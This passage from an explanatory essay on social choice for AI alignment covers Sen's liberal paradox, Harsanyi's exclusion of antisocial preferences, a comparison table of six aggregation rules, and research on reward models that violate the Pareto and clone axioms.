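The product can also be zero for every option. In one of Moulin's examples, an office must choose among six music programmes for five people. One person gets a utility of 10 from music they like and another gets 3, but both get 0 from music they dislike, and no programme suits both. The other three get 5 or 6 from music they like and 1 otherwise. Every programme therefore has a product of zero, and without lotteries the product can't be used to rank a programme that suits three people above one that suits two. Maximizing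 the sum selects a programme that suits two people, with a total of 18, while leximin selects one that suits three, with a total of 16.

People may disagree about which outcome is worst. A fanatic's favourite outcome, in which the AI torments all heretics, is the heretics' worst. If the AI instead measures each person's gains from their own worst outcome, people's fear of torture again weakens their bargaining position.

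### Preferences about other people

All these criteria depend only on utilities, so they cannot directly protect a right. According to Berdoz and Wattenhofer, this follows from the conditions behind their list, because any rule that satisfies them can use other information only to break ties. An AI that gives rights more weight than that has to violate one of the conditions.

In 1970 Sen proved a related result, the liberal paradox. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* summarizes it, the Pareto criterion is incompatible with letting each person decide between even one pair of personal alternatives. Sen's example concerns a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would like to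 read it, but would rather the prude had to read it.

If each man decides what he reads, the prude's preference ranks "nobody reads the book" above "the prude reads it", and the lewd man's preference ranks "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so the three options form a cycle. An AI that respects every unanimous preference must override at least one man's choice about his own reading.

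One reply is that the two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book. This treats rights as something people may trade, which seems reasonable when the right is to decide whether to read a novel. But someone would have to check that the prude was really reading, and a person under threat might sign away a much more important right.

Harsanyi offered a different remedy in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), arguing that a utilitarian should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so the hostile part of someone's personality is excluded from the moral community, though the person still belongs to it.

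This would remove the leverage of a misanthrope who wishes other people did not exist, since nothing he wants for himself conflicts with their existence. It also means that the unanimity premise of Harsanyi's own theorem applies only to edited preferences, and whoever edits them has to distinguish, for example, Ben's envy of Ann's wealth from his sincere belief that her share is unfair. Cederborg's filter, which counts some preferences about Steve only if Steve approves, would give him part of this decision.

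Excluding malicious preferences does not resolve Sen's paradox, however, because the prude may sincerely want to protect the lewd man's character. To avoid the cycle, the AI would also have to ignore well-meant preferences about other people's private lives. The lewd man would then read the book, although both men prefer that the prude read it. The AI would likewise ignore a mother's wish that her adult son stop smoking.

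### Six rules and seven tests

The table compares six rules. "Safe" means the change in the column heading does not produce the failure, and "exposed" means it can. The first column shows whether linear utilities lead to a corner solution. "Threats" are harms that someone could inflict but does not want to.

| Rule | Linear utilities | Rescaling one person | Moved baseline | Threats | Misreporting | One hostile person | Change in who exists |
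|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto improvement | Partly safe: permits corners but does not seek them | Safe: uses only rankings | Exposed: the baseline decides what is allowed | Exposed if the baseline assumes threats are carried out | Exposed: a feigned objection is a veto | Exposed: can block everything | Partly safe: forbids killing, but has no clear verdict on births |
| Sum | Exposed: one person gets everything | Exposed: larger numbers win | Safe: subtracting constants changes nothing | Safe: unused threats do not affect the total | Exposed: exaggeration pays | Partly safe: others outweigh all but intense hostility | Exposed: the total favours crowds, the average a few |
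| Maximin | Safe: equalizes utilities | Exposed: changes who is worst off | Safe for levels, exposed for gains | Safe for levels, exposed for gains | Exposed: feigned misery pays | Exposed: has priority if worst off | Exposed: removing the worst-off raises the minimum |
| Nash product | Partly safe: corners return if the fallback is terrible | Safe: units do not matter | Exposed: a better fallback earns more | Exposed if threats set the fallback | Exposed: feigned risk tolerance pays | Partly safe: depends on the fallback and on numbers | Exposed: an extra person's unit affects the ranking |
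| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Safe: equalizes fractions of the largest gains | Safe: fractions have no unit | Exposed: a better fallback earns more | Exposed if threats set the fallback | Exposed: feigned risk tolerance pays | Exposed: can claim half, whatever the numbers | Exposed: fewer claimants get larger fractions |
| Random dictatorship | Exposed: the winner takes everything | Safe: uses only favourites | Safe: has no baseline | Safe: involves no bargaining | Safe: lying never helps | Partly safe: rarely wins, but then decides everything | Exposed: copying and killing change the odds |

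The nine selfish people and the misanthrope illustrate the column on hostility. Maximin lets nobody exist, because the misanthrope is the worst-off whenever anyone does. Summed utility is the same whether or not each selfish person exists, since their existence is worth 1 to them and −1 to him. If the fallbacks come from Kosoy's recursion, the Nash product lets each of the nine exist with a probability of 90%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with a probability of only 50%. With 900 selfish people, the probability rises to 99.9% under Nash and stays at 50% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore deals with a lone misanthrope much worse than Nash does, although it copes better with a terrible fallback.

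In the last column, the Nash product loses its main advantage, scale invariance, which holds only while the number of people is fixed. Adding a person multiplies the product by that person's gain. A gain of 0.5 halves the product, but the same gain measured in units a tenth as large is 5, which makes the product five times as high.

The columns on rescaling and baselines reflect the choice that Arrow's theorem imposes. The sum and maximin compare people directly, so they need no baseline, but whoever sets the scales can change the result. The two bargaining solutions avoid this by measuring gains from a fallback, but whoever sets the fallback can change the result. Random dictatorship needs neither a common scale nor a fallback, but it lets one randomly chosen person decide everything. The CoCo and ROSE values differ mainly in the column on threats, where the ROSE value resists unconditional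 threats.

### Axioms in alignment training

Developers who want a model to satisfy one of these criteria first have to collect enough information about people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the rest 1. The sums are equal, but the Nash product favours the first response. Developers can't detect this difference if each annotator makes only one comparison, because a population that hardly cares can produce the same data as one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

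Zhong and colleagues make the choice of criterion explicit. They estimate a separate reward for each group, then train one policy to maximize the sum, product or minimum of those rewards. They evaluate each policy using cautious reward estimates to allow for errors. They take the groups and their weights as given and assume that people answer honestly.

Ordinary reward training can violate even the Pareto principle. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle for a model, such as "be helpful" or "avoid toxic language", as a voter. Ge and colleagues had already shown that a simple reward model can score response A above response B even when every voter prefers B.

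Hollender and Kraiczy explain this with a single-voter example. Suppose responses have two features, and the voter gives the first a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so the voter ranks them A, C, B. If developers limit the overall size of the reward model's weights, training puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because clearly separating A from the other two reduces the training error most. The model then ranks B above C. With several voters, disagreement can have the same effect as an explicit limit, because large weights increase the training error when voters contradict each other.

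A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the violation can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

With the right training data, a linear reward model provably never violates a unanimous preference, even on comparisons it has not seen. The training comparisons must all have the same length and cover all directions in feature space equally, and at least two voters must want different things. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but even coverage may require reweighting the data or collecting more. The theorem covers an idealized dataset, and respecting unanimity is a weak requirement. A large group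 of annotators will rarely agree unanimously, so the result matters most when the voters are a short list of principles.

Even with such data, the reward model may contradict a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. With two groups of voters, a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's wishes to the other's when a group's share passed 50%. Developers may prefer a gradual change.

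Another axiom requires that adding near-copies of a response not change how the others rank. Reward models violate it because they tend to rank responses by Borda scores, which count the comparisons each response wins. Suppose ten annotators rank responses A, B and C. Six prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to A to C, and one prefers B to C to A. A wins 15 comparisons and B wins 14. If the dataset also contains two paraphrases of C, A wins 33 and B wins 34, so B overtakes A although nobody's opinion has changed and C is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The three versions of C then count roughly as one, and A stays ahead. Developers still have to decide what makes two responses similar.

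An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review ways to build axioms into learned systems. A network can treat everyone alike by design if reordering its inputs can't change its result. Strategyproofness is harder to build in, so developers often add a training penalty based on the most anyone could gain by lying. The training program has to search for the best lie to calculate this penalty. If the search misses it, the penalty is too small, and a system that looks strategyproof in training may still reward someone who finds a better lie.
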